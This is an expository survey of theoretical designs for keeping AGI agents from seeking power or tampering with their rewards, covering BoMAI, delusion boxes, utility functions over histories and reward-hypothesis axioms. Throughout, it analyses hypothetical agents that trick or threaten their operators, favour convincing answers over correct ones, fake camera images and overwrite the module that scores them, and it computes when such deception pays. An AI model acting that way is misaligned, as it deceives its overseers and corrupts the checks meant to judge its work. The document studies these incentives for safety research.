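*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a design meant to keep human-supplied reward while removing the agent's incentive to gain power over the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator in the room reads the text that BoMAI prints on a screen, then types back text and a reward between 0 and 1.

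BoMAI works in episodes of $m$ steps and chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives 0 for any remaining steps. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until all the episode's rewards have been fixed. Gaining power outside therefore cannot increase the reward that BoMAI maximises. Later episodes do not change this because, although BoMAI learns from all its past episodes, it does not plan for future ones.

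This reasoning describes BoMAI's true situation, but BoMAI has to learn what that situation is. The computer stores the rewards in memory, and someone could alter the memory later. BoMAI might form a model in which its reward is the number finally stored in memory, not the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the past as well as the correct one does, so the ambiguity between message and referent arises even in the sealed room. Acting on this model, BoMAI could try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would eventually change the stored number.

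Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter address it through the prior. Each of BoMAI's models is a Turing machine with two work tapes. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape, on which it can calculate how the outside world has changed. During an episode it can use only a tape of $\ell$ cells, and its starting weight shrinks with the length of that tape:

$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

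A model in which the outside world affects the reward during an episode needs more cells on the short tape than one in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens, because it has to represent the outside world as well as the room. With $\beta = 1/2$, twenty extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million.

The safety theorem concerns benign models. A model is benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on any outside event that results from BoMAI's actions in the same episode. BoMAI plans with whichever single model is currently most probable, and the theorem states that

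$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode onwards, this model is always benign}) = 1.$$

The proof combines three claims. The most probable model eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's own behaviour accurately. If the penalty is severe enough, that model also very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model. If all three hold, the model BoMAI ends up with must be benign.

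The argument depends mostly on the third fact, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call the Space Requirements Assumption. It is plausible because tracking a room and the world outside should take more memory than tracking the room alone. In support, they found that the memory use of above-median agents on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of reinforcement learning programs, increased with the size of the environment. They present this only as a proof of concept, and it provides little evidence about the most memory-efficient possible model of a room with a person in it.

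The result also requires that BoMAI's models include the true environment, that no information leaves the sealed room during an episode, and that nobody tampers with the computer. It holds only in the limit. For the period before BoMAI settles on a benign model, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue informally that BoMAI should learn that an open door ends its reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A more severe penalty makes the final outcome safer but gives the true model less initial weight relative to simpler, wrong ones, so BoMAI may need more evidence to find it.

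BoMAI also provably remains useful. A human mentor, separate from the operator, controls some whole episodes, and does so more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. The probability of a mentor-controlled episode falls towards zero, and in the limit BoMAI collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. This theorem does not depend on the assumption about memory.

BoMAI still has an incentive to control its reward inside the room. It may give the operator a convincing answer instead of a correct one, because the operator can reward only what seems right. The paper suggests bringing in a better-informed team for the next episode and asking BoMAI for the best argument against its proposal. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator enters a high reward. The paper treats this as more serious, but argues that such a threat would rarely be credible,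 since the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

### Other ways to weaken the incentive

BoMAI combines a short horizon with confinement, which is more reliable than a short horizon alone. On Hear This Idea, Cohen said he found it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards over the next hour. But if the agent could stop the clock that marks the end of the hour, the time limit would help only if stopping the clock took longer than an hour. Many developers will also want agents that plan for longer than an hour.

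Cohen and colleagues discuss four other approaches, including risk aversion, and their biggest concerns about each. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that keeps a set of plausible models and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it. An unprecedented plan, such as seizing control of the reward, will look bad under at least one model. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act, and in time it earns at least as much reward as the mentor. It is hard to choose how pessimistic to make the agent, because it may attempt something drastic if it keeps too few models and may never improve on the mentor if it keeps too many.

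Another way to avoid the problem is to use an imitation learner, which predicts what a person would do and does that. Cohen considers this the safest option, since no human has ever taken over the world and an accurate imitator would not either. Some other safety researchers disagree. But imitation gives developers little of the superhuman performance they may want.

Quantilization is a compromise between imitation and maximisation. A quantilizer copies only the human behaviour that scores above some percentile for reward. Its safety depends on how the imitator handles uncertainty. Suppose the imitator gives a bizarre plan a probability of one in a million because it cannot rule the plan out, although no human would ever carry it out. A quantilizer that selects the best trillionth of behaviour will choose that plan if it has the highest predicted reward, just as a maximiser would, because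 the plan's probability is a million times larger than the fraction being selected. To fix this, Cohen suggests an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a human would take, and asks for a demonstration otherwise.

Inverse reinforcement learning has no reward signal. The agent watches what people do, infers the goal behind their actions, and pursues that goal. Cohen argues that the two models reappear here. People may have acted as they did because the results were good for them, but their actions also reliably caused records of human behaviour to enter the agent's computer. An agent that took the second effect to be the goal would try to seize the computer and make sure such records kept entering it. Cohen thinks an agent might be more likely to dismiss this reading from the start than the corresponding one about reward.

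## Does a utility function over the whole history remove the incentive?

Confinement, short horizons and pessimism leave the reward in place and limit what the agent can or will do to get more of it. A more direct remedy is to remove the reward from the percept and have the agent score its history with a built-in utility function. Such an agent has no reason to seize the judge's keyboard, because the number the judge enters no longer affects its score. It may still have a reason to tamper with its camera, depending on the utility function.

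### Writing the goal into the agent

Dewey described this design in *Learning What to Value* and named it the observation-utility maximiser. It plans as AIXI does, but a utility function $U$ of the complete history replaces the sum of rewards:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} U(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_m e_m)\; \xi(e_1 \ldots e_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m).$$

Each percept $e$ is now just an observation, and $\xi$ is the same mixture over environments as before. Despite the design's name, $U$ can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

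Anja Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012) makes the same replacement in AIXI. Heinisch pictures AIXI as an agent that wants the bars on a screen to be as high as possible but cannot connect them to any pattern in the world. The function $U$ is meant to supply that connection. Heinisch calls this a "strictly harder problem" for the designer, who has to know $U$ in advance, but also a "strictly safer approach". Both judgements depend on reward being a special case of utility. A designer who can choose any $U$ can still choose the sum of rewards, so the best available utility function is at least as safe as reward, though a badly chosen one may be no safer. A commenter on Heinisch's post objected that the agent can use only sensory data to distinguish real from apparent utility.

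Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, had already separated two things that $U$ combines. People usually care about some outcome $x$ in the world, such as the temperature of a room, and the history is only evidence about it. If $v(x)$ is the value of the outcome, the utility of a complete history is

$$U(h) = \sum_x v(x)\, P(x \mid h).$$

The designer therefore has to specify what is good and how to infer it from the history. Hay's example is a thermostat that should keep a room at a set temperature. Hay assumes a perfect thermometer, so the inferred temperature is the reading. This assumption is harmless while the agent can only switch a heater on and off. An agent that could hold a warm cloth against the thermometer would score just as well by doing that as by heating the room.

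Wyeth and Hutter later rigorously defined a general class of such utility functions. The rest of this section assumes that the agent can compute its expected utility and find a best action.

### Functions of the observations alone

Suppose that $U$ depends only on the observations, so that $U(h) = g(o_1 \ldots o_m)$ for some function $g$. A delusion box can produce any sequence of observations, including one that maximizes $g$. So whatever $g$ is, an agent that is certain it has a box can always reach the maximum, and honest play can at best equal that.

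Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that is unsure whether the box exists. Their goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 at the step when its observations satisfy a goal, and 0 at every other step. It can reach the goal only once. Utility $k$ steps ahead is weighted by $2^{-k}$, so the agent prefers to reach the goal quickly.

For the chess agent, the goal could be that the camera images form a complete legal game in which the agent, playing White, gives checkmate. A single faked picture of a mate would fail this test. But White can checkmate in as few as three moves (1. e4 f6 2. d4 g5 3. Qh5), so the agent can pass with three false images, two showing foolish replies by the opponent and one showing the final position.

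Let $|o^{+}|$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and $\ell$ the number of actions the agent would need without the box. As before, $P$ is the agent's probability that the box exists. The two plans compare as follows:

$$\text{box: at least } P \cdot 2^{-|o^{+}|} \qquad\qquad \text{honest play: } 2^{-\ell}.$$

The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

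$$P > 2^{\,|o^{+}| - \ell}.$$

If honest play would take ten moves, the box is worth at least $P/8$ and honest play is worth 1/1024, so the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds 1/128. If the honest win would take 40 moves, the threshold falls below one in a hundred billion. Ring and Orseau also assume that honest play is sure to succeed. If the agent had only an even chance of winning in ten moves, the threshold would be 1/256.

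These thresholds are far below the 2/3 for a reward maximiser that averages 0.5, mostly because the goal-seeker discounts so steeply that each step it saves doubles the value of the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step instead of ½, the threshold in the ten-move case would be $0.99^{7}$, or about 0.93. The goal-seeker also has less reason to defend the box, because it can collect its utility only once. After three false images it has nothing more to gain, whereas the reward maximiser benefits from continued false reward for as far ahead as it plans.

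Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It predicts the observation that its mixture over environments makes most probable. Each wrong prediction rules out environments holding at least half of the remaining weight. The agent therefore makes at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it learns an environment with prior weight $\rho(q)$.

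The agent can use the box before it has learned the whole environment. Suppose the environments with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, and the true one among them has a weight of $2^{-500}$. The agent needs about 20 errors to become convinced that it has a box, but might make about 500 before it could predict everything the inner environment does. Once the environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to send something predictable, such as a black image at every step. The chess agent would do this to avoid seeing a human opponent's moves, which are hard to predict.

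The gain is limited if the environment is a deterministic program, as Ring and Orseau assume. With the numbers above, the box prevents at most about 480 errors, however long the agent lives. An agent that had already learned its environment would gain nothing. The argument is strongest for an environment so complex that the agent would keep making errors throughout the period it plans for.

Unlike the reward maximiser, both agents have to overwrite the camera images. Ring and Orseau describe them as blinding themselves to the real world, and consider this closer to human drug use. If the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the prediction-seeker needs information about the world to avoid danger, but gathering that information leads to prediction errors.

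### What the actions add

*Model-based Utility Functions* argues that a utility function must depend on the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent cannot account for the fact that some actions would prevent it from observing the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that the utility functions of reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents exclude actions, "so we should expect them to choose to self-delude". *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls the ability to include actions the main advantage of utility functions over reward.

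In Ring and Orseau's model the remedy takes one line. Each action contains the program $d_t$ that the box will run, so the history records every use of the box. The designer can keep the old test $g$ and add a condition:

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} g(o_1 \ldots o_n) & \text{if } d_1, \ldots, d_n \text{ all leave the observations unchanged,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Using the box is now worth 0 for every value of $P$, while honest play is worth as much as before. The goal-seeker therefore never uses the box, even if it is certain that the box exists.

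The condition has to concern the right part of the action. Suppose the designer required only that White's moves in the images match the moves the agent sent. The agent could send 1. e4, 2. d4 and 3. Qh5 as real moves and use the box to fake the opponent's replies. White's moves would all match, even though the game on the board had gone differently.

Making the utility function depend on actions is not enough to remove the incentive either. The prediction-seeker's utility already depends on its past actions, because the agent uses them to predict what comes next. It still uses the box, because correctly predicting a false image scores as much as correctly predicting a real one.

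Outside the model, actions are not labelled by whether they tamper with the camera. When a chess-playing robot commands its motors to raise its arm by 20 centimetres, the arm might lift a bishop off the board or hold a photograph in front of the lens. A list of forbidden commands cannot separate the two cases, so the utility function would have to evaluate each command given everything that came before it.

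*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* explains why the rule is hard to state. Some changes to what the agent observes are legitimate, such as when it turns its head. And a photograph placed in front of the camera leaves the camera working but changes how its images relate to the features that matter for the task, here the positions of the pieces. In the paper, a change counts as tampering only if it takes this relationship outside its intended range. A history function would need some way to determine that range from actions and images.

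A follow-up to Heinisch's post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, regards including actions as only a small improvement. A function could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the rule. This is a serious problem because the agent maximises utility. If the designer penalises 999 ways to deceive the camera but misses one, those penalties don't make the remaining method any less attractive. A broader rule would deter useful actions too. For example, a function that withholds utility whenever the arm comes near the lens would discourage the robot from wiping off dust.

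### A function that rewards one policy

In principle, a designer can avoid all these gaps. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* states in Claim 7 that if some deterministic policy performs the task reliably, then there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. This function takes the entire history as input, so it serves as the utility function discussed in this section.

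The proof is short. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the reliable policy, and let

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k = \pi^{*}(h_{<k}) \text{ for every } k \le t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi^{*}$ receives 1 at every step, which is the maximum. If it ever departs from $\pi^{*}$, it receives 0 from then on, even if it later returns. Every optimal agent therefore follows $\pi^{*}$. Tampering to create false images cannot help the agent, even if the images change what $\pi^{*}$ prescribes later, because the tampering itself ends the agent's reward.

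The paper illustrates this with a small grid on which an agent should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles, up and to the right of it, and the original reward counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a false diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to its camera. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four tiles of its view with false diamonds and then visiting the goal area. A history-based function can reward it only for moving one step up, then going right, then stopping. This sequence delivers the real diamond, and the agent gains nothing from visiting the special tile.

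*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a more permissive version. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. A function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$ makes intended behaviour optimal. $H$ may contain many different ways to do the task, so the function need not single out one policy. The paper requires only that $H$ not be empty, but the argument needs a stronger condition when outcomes depend on chance. If $H$ contained only histories in which a coin lands heads, no policy could guarantee one of them. Claim 7 therefore requires a policy that performs the task reliably.

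Both arguments prove that a suitable function exists but don't show how to find it. To write down $R_t$ for chess, the designer has to include a complete program for $\pi^{*}$, which must already play well and leave the camera alone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* acknowledges that it would be easier to run that program directly. The agent would not need to learn or plan, since it would only have to look up the next move. Leike and colleagues list questions that their existence proof leaves open, including whether a system could learn the function from a reasonable amount of data and whether it would generalise correctly.

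The same construction works for bad policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal for the utility function

$$u^{\pi}(h_{<t}\, a_t e_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_{<t}), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This function checks only the latest action, so $\pi$ remains optimal even after a mistake. The policy could be to resign every game on the first move or to run the delusion box forever. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) similarly shows that in Markov decision processes every policy is optimal under some reward function, and that a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one.

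We can therefore predict almost nothing about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises some utility function over histories. Some of these functions make tampering worthless and others make it the entire goal, so any safety has to come from the particular function the designer chooses. Even a well-chosen function protects only against input tampering, because if the agent can install a different function, the original no longer determines how much utility it receives.

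### What a useful function would have to recognise

A designer wants a function that recognises success and leaves the agent to find out how to achieve it. This is feasible for chess if the agent's actions are restricted enough. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent plays through a text interface by sending strings such as "Knight F3". A history function could count a win only if every string was a legal move when it was sent. The rules of chess define the legal moves, so the designer does not have to foresee which other strings might exploit a bug in the interface. The function does not specify which moves are good, so the agent still has to find them.

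The robot has no such list. Its utility function would have to compute from motor commands and camera images whether the pieces are really in a checkmate position. That includes checking whether the camera still points at the board, whether anything covers the lens, and whether the replies come from the opponent or an accomplice of the agent. *Model-based Utility Functions* argues more generally that nobody can define a good utility function of observations without some knowledge of the environment.

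Hay notes that the agent can test its predictions of the next percept at every step, but usually cannot test its inference from the history to the outcome, because it has no separate access to the outcome. Suppose one utility function always treats the camera image as accurate, and another does so only if the arm has not put anything in front of the lens. Two agents with these functions can have the same beliefs about every future image. No image will ever show the first agent that its function is wrong, because the functions differ in which histories count as a win, not in which images the agents expect. A reward maximiser avoids this problem only because the reward it values is part of the percept.

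A designer can make the inference easier by requiring better evidence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* observes that a reward function can withhold reward unless the history makes it clear that the task was completed, which gives the agent a reason to provide that evidence. The chess function might require the robot to film the final position from several angles, with its arm in view, before crediting the win. An honest robot could do this in a few steps, while a dishonest one would have to fake several consistent views, which raises $|o^{+}|$ and slows the deception. But if the robot has a device that can generate any images, and the function does not recognise the commands that switch it on, the extra views only lengthen the string the robot has to fake.

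## Is such a utility function just reward under another name?

A working agent has to compute its utility function somewhere. If one part of the agent computes a number and the rest acts to make that number large, the number looks much like a reward that the agent gives itself. Curt Welch, Tim Tyler and Bill Hibbard raised versions of this objection to Dewey's observation-utility maximiser in April 2011, a few months before Dewey's paper appeared in print.

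### The exchange with Dewey

In a Usenet thread with the same title as Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*, Tyler (2011) recommended Dewey's work. Welch replied that any physical version of the agent needs hardware to calculate expected utility, so the agent amounts to two machines, one that calculates a value and one that picks actions to maximise the first one's output. Dewey had argued that very intelligent reward maximisers behave badly, and Welch thought the same argument applied to the second machine. Welch didn't think it mattered whether the calculating hardware was called part of the agent or part of the environment, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that it could modify the hardware.

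Hibbard made the objection with a formula. Set the reward to 0 at every step before the last, and set the last reward to the utility of the complete history:

$$r_1 = \ldots = r_{m-1} = 0, \qquad r_m = U(h).$$

A reward maximiser with these rewards behaves exactly like Dewey's agent.

Dewey replied to Hibbard that rewards, by definition, come from the environment as part of the percept, so a designer cannot turn a formula into a reward by writing $r_m$ in front of it. The reply to Welch was that a reward maximiser predicts what its rewarder will do and may manipulate that rewarder, whereas a utility maximiser scores each possible future with its current utility function. Replacing that function would not raise any future's current score, so the agent has no reason to replace it unless the function itself assigns value to the change.

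Tyler took a position in between. If the critic (the part that scores outcomes) belongs to the agent, the designer can build in the goal, whereas an agent with an external critic has to work out the goal from its rewards. Tyler imagined an agent that had tried actions D and E in the same two situations, and had received a reward of 1 each time for D and 3 each time for E. A reward maximiser would probably choose E next, but an agent with a built-in utility function could still prefer D. Welch answered that the designer also sets the rewards, and a designer who wanted D would not reward E more. Tyler still expected agents like Dewey's to tamper with themselves unless their designers took special care.

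### Translating in both directions

The function defined earlier, $u(h) = r_{|h|}$, is enough to turn reward into utility. Orseau and Ring call it an unfiltered copy of the reward signal in their first paper in the proceedings volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011).

For the opposite translation, take an environment $\nu$ that sends only observations, and attach a module that reads the history after each step and emits $r_t = u(h_t)$ as reward. A reward maximiser that knows both $\nu$ and the module computes

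$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_o \nu(o \mid h a)\,\bigl[\, u(h a o) + V(h a o) \,\bigr].$$

This is also the utility maximiser's formula, so the two agents give every action the same value at every step. The reward gives the first agent no new information, because the rest of the history already determines it. The result also holds for a mixture over environments if every hypothesis in the mixture includes the same module.

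AIXI's mixture does not have this form, because it also contains programs in which the reward follows some other rule. AIXI would therefore have to learn $u$ from the rewards it receives, which is the difference Tyler noticed. It would also keep programs in which some untried action changes the module's output. Experience gathered without tampering cannot rule these programs out, just as it cannot show whether the reward is the number on Cohen's box or the number the camera records.

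### Where the two agents part

Suppose a chess program sends its moves as text and has one decision left. Its utility function gives 1 if the record of moves shows a win and 0 otherwise. It can play on, which wins with probability 0.7, or send a command that makes the module computing its utility output 1 whatever the record shows. Sending the command uses up its remaining time, so it loses the game.

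| Action | Expected output of the module | Expected utility of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Play on | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Overwrite the module | 1 | 0 |

The reward maximiser overwrites the module, while the utility maximiser keeps playing. If the command works only with probability $q$, and the module otherwise reports the loss correctly, the reward maximiser sends the command when $q$ exceeds 0.7. The utility maximiser values the command at 0 for every $q$.

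If an agent tampers with its inputs so that a false image enters the history that both it and the module read, $u(h)$ and the module's output rise together, so the two agents have the same reason to deceive the camera. Their incentives differ only if the module has its own copy of the history and the agent can corrupt that copy alone.

Welch's description of two machines fits two designs. In one, the planner predicts a future history and evaluates it with the present utility function. In the other, the planner predicts the number the calculating hardware will output in that future. Only the second design gives the agent a reason to alter the hardware. Orseau and Ring use the first design even for agents that can rewrite their own code. These agents always evaluate future choices with their present utility function.

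But Welch did not expect practical machines to plan like this. Welch had in mind something like TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from each position. After a game, the program moves its estimates for the positions it has seen towards 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. If such a program happened to overwrite the module that reports the result, its estimates for the positions leading up to the overwrite would rise as if it had won. So the objection applies to a system that learns values from the module's actual output, even if the designer calls that output utility.

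### What a sum of rewards can express

*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) uses "reward" and "utility" interchangeably on the grounds that a designer can find a reward function to represent any finite preference ordering over states, and vice versa. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *agi will have learnt utility functions*, objected that AIXI has an input channel for reward and therefore no utility function. This objection concerns where the reward or utility value comes from, which is a separate question from which goals a reward can represent.

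Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis concerns representation. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. It has to satisfy five axioms:

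1. Completeness requires the goal to rank any two distributions $A$ and $B$, although it may rank them as equally good.
2. Transitivity requires that if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
3. Independence requires that mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
4. Continuity requires that if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$ in the ranking, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
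5. Temporal γ-indifference requires that putting the same transition $t$, an observation and an action, in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A preference satisfies them exactly when some utility function on histories represents it by its expected value. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five hold exactly when this function also has the form

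$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$. The reward $r(t)$ is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest observation and action. The factor $\gamma(t)$ is a discount that can change from one transition to the next. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had already found that memoryless preferences may need such a multiplier, and that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if they also satisfy an additivity axiom.

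In the main theorem, $r$ is a fixed function that the agent can compute from its own observations and actions. Under the definitions used for AIXI, $r$ is therefore a built-in utility function that adds up over steps. The paper also covers a designer who computes the reward from separate observations and sends it to the agent, but it assumes the reward arrives unchanged. The theorem therefore shows which goals a reward can encode, but does not settle whether an agent would try to control the reward.

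### A goal that needs memory

Suppose a program plays two games as White, and its designer wants it to open one with 1. e4 and the other with 1. d4, in either order. Treat each opening as one step. The observation before the second game shows the starting position and the number of the game, but not how the first game began. Let $x$ be the reward for e4 in the second game and $y$ the reward for d4. The designer's preference requires

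$$\gamma(\text{e4})\,(y - x) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma(\text{d4})\,(x - y) > 0.$$

The first inequality requires $y > x$ and the second requires $x > y$, so no Markov reward satisfies both. Bowling and colleagues analyse an example with the same structure, in which an agent should take opposite actions in two states, and trace the failure to the fifth axiom.

A designer who only needs one acceptable way to play can avoid the problem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes that a Markov reward can single out any deterministic memoryless policy, so the designer could reward e4 in the first game and d4 in the second. The agent would satisfy the preference as long as it chose both openings itself. But if a human chose d4 for the first game, the agent would play d4 again in the second.

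Letting the reward depend on the whole history removes the obstacle. Bowling and colleagues define it as the change in utility that a new transition brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

If the utility after successive steps is 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, and each reward is the change in utility, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which add up to 1. The intermediate utilities cancel in the same way for every finite history, so a sum of rewards can represent any utility function of a finite history, up to a constant. The first four axioms are then sufficient. However, whoever computes the reward may have to remember everything that has happened.

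In AIXI's environments, each reward can depend on the full history, so the limits of Markov reward do not apply to AIXI. In the example, a judge who remembers the first opening can type a 1 if the second one differs. The designer could also leave the first game's score sheet in view of the camera, which would give a Markov reward the information it lacks.

The same problem arises in robotics. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that predicts rewards from camera images. The model can assign the same reward to identical images from situations that differ in a hidden but relevant way. According to the paper, a memory or access to the whole trajectory would make such a reward theoretically sound. The reward would then be Markov with respect to a belief about the hidden state instead of the state itself.

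### Goals outside the first four axioms

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) warns that a goal expressed as a Markov reward must obey all five axioms. Completeness excludes goals with incomparable values, which some philosophers consider happiness and justice to be. Independence excludes many goals that are sensitive to risk. The paper asks researchers to know what reward leaves out and to consider other ways of describing goals, but it does not ask them to abandon reward.

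A limit on risk can violate independence, because mixing two strategies with the same third option can reverse which one is preferred. Suppose a chess program should win as often as possible while losing at most 10 per cent of its games. Strategy $A$ always draws. Strategy $B$ wins 80 per cent of games and loses 20 per cent, which breaks the limit, so $A$ is better. Now suppose a fair coin decides before each game whether the program uses its strategy or draws. With $A$ it still never wins. With $B$ it wins 40 per cent of games and loses 10 per cent, which is within the limit, so $B$ is now better.

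*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses this kind of reversal to argue that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent goals with such limits. Having several aims does not by itself cause the problem, since a fixed formula can combine aims such as relieving hunger and thirst into one number.

An agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function over histories, $U(h)$, obeys the first four axioms whatever $U$ is, so it cannot represent the 10 per cent limit either. These exclusions are therefore an objection to maximising the expected value of any single number.

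*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines what happens without continuity. It considers a goal for which any chance of a disaster, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. No finite penalty can express this goal. With a penalty of a million for a disaster and a reward of one for a win, the agent will accept a risk of disaster slightly below one in a million to secure the win. The paper instead represents the goal with two numbers. The agent first compares the probabilities of avoiding disaster, and considers expected reward only if those are equal. Under a suitable version of the fifth axiom, the formula for $u(t \cdot h)$ still holds, with vectors in place of single numbers.

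A universal agent would have trouble using such a goal. Its mixture gives disaster some probability after almost any action, and that probability will rarely be exactly the same for two actions. The first number would therefore determine nearly every choice, and the agent would hardly ever consider whether it was winning.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists ranked rewards of this kind, constraints, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic among the goal languages that can express more than Markov reward. Temporal logic can state requirements about the order of events, such as opening the two games differently, but a history-dependent reward can capture such requirements too. Ranked rewards and limits on expected losses go beyond what either reward or an ordinary utility function can express.

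## Can a universal agent be defined for any utility function?

Dewey and Heinisch limited their agents to a fixed number of steps. With finitely many actions and percepts, such an agent has only finitely many deterministic policies, so for any utility function, some policy has the highest expected utility. An agent with an unlimited number of steps has infinitely many policies, and there may be no best one. It must also assign utilities to incomplete histories, because some of its hypotheses can stop predicting percepts after finitely many steps. Wyeth and Hutter address both problems for an agent that keeps AIXI's mixture over environments but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over histories.

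### Goals with no best policy

In one example, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and receives a single reward the first time it takes action 1. If it does so at step $t$, the reward is $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. No policy is optimal, because taking action 1 a step later always gives a larger reward, but never taking it gives none.

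An agent that always took the more promising action would wait forever and receive a utility of 0, the lowest possible. At every step, it could still get a utility arbitrarily close to 1 by acting later, but acting now would give it less.

Discounting solves the problem. If the payment at step $t$ is worth $\gamma^t(1 - 1/t)$, waiting one more step helps only while

$$\frac{1}{t^2} > 1 - \gamma.$$

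With $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent does best to act at step 10 or 11, which are equally good.

Some ways of limiting the look-ahead still fail. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe a similar environment and an agent that always gives equal weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and ignores later ones. At first it could collect 1/2 immediately or 2/3 one step later, so it plans to wait one step. When that step comes, it can get 3/4 by waiting one more, so it waits again. A best plan exists at every step, but the agent keeps replacing it and never collects anything.

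Wyeth and Hutter guarantee an optimal policy by requiring the utility function to be continuous. Let $h$ be an infinite history and $h_{1:n}$ its first $n$ steps. The function $U$ is continuous if, for every $h$,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty}\, \inf_{h' \text{ starts with } h_{1:n}} U(h') \;=\; U(h) \;=\; \lim_{n \to \infty}\, \sup_{h' \text{ starts with } h_{1:n}} U(h').$$

In other words, a long enough beginning of a history determines the whole history's utility to any desired precision. The payment example fails this condition for the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has utility 0, but after any number of steps the agent could still earn nearly 1. A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 meets the condition, because the rewards after step $n$ can add at most $\gamma^{n+1}/(1-\gamma)$.

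To see why continuity is enough, take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest attainable level. Only finitely many first actions are possible, so infinitely many of these policies choose the same one. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second step, and so on. These shared choices define a single policy. By continuity, policies that agree for a long time have almost the same expected utility, so this policy reaches the highest level. In the payment example, the same construction yields the policy of waiting forever, whose utility is far below that of the policies used to construct it.

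Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. The goal of taking action 1 at least once is not continuous, yet the agent can achieve it immediately. Continuity excludes goals that concern only the infinite future, such as winning infinitely many games of chess, because no finite history brings the agent closer to success or failure.

Continuity also affects how a designer could write a rule against using the delusion box. A function that gives 1 to an infinite history in which the agent never uses the box, and 0 to any other, is not continuous. The designer could instead use a function that adds $2^{-t}$ for each step $t$ before the first use, which is continuous and under which the agent still does best by never using the box.

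### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The second problem comes from AIXI's hypotheses. Some programs print a few percepts and then halt, or compute forever without printing anything more. AIXI has to include them in its mixture because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will keep printing. The probabilities that a hypothesis $\nu$ gives to the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

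$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a).$$

Suppose a hypothesis gives the last move of a chess game a 0.6 probability of winning and a 0.3 probability of losing, and predicts nothing else. The probabilities sum to only 0.9, so the agent needs some way to count the missing 0.1 when it calculates expected utility.

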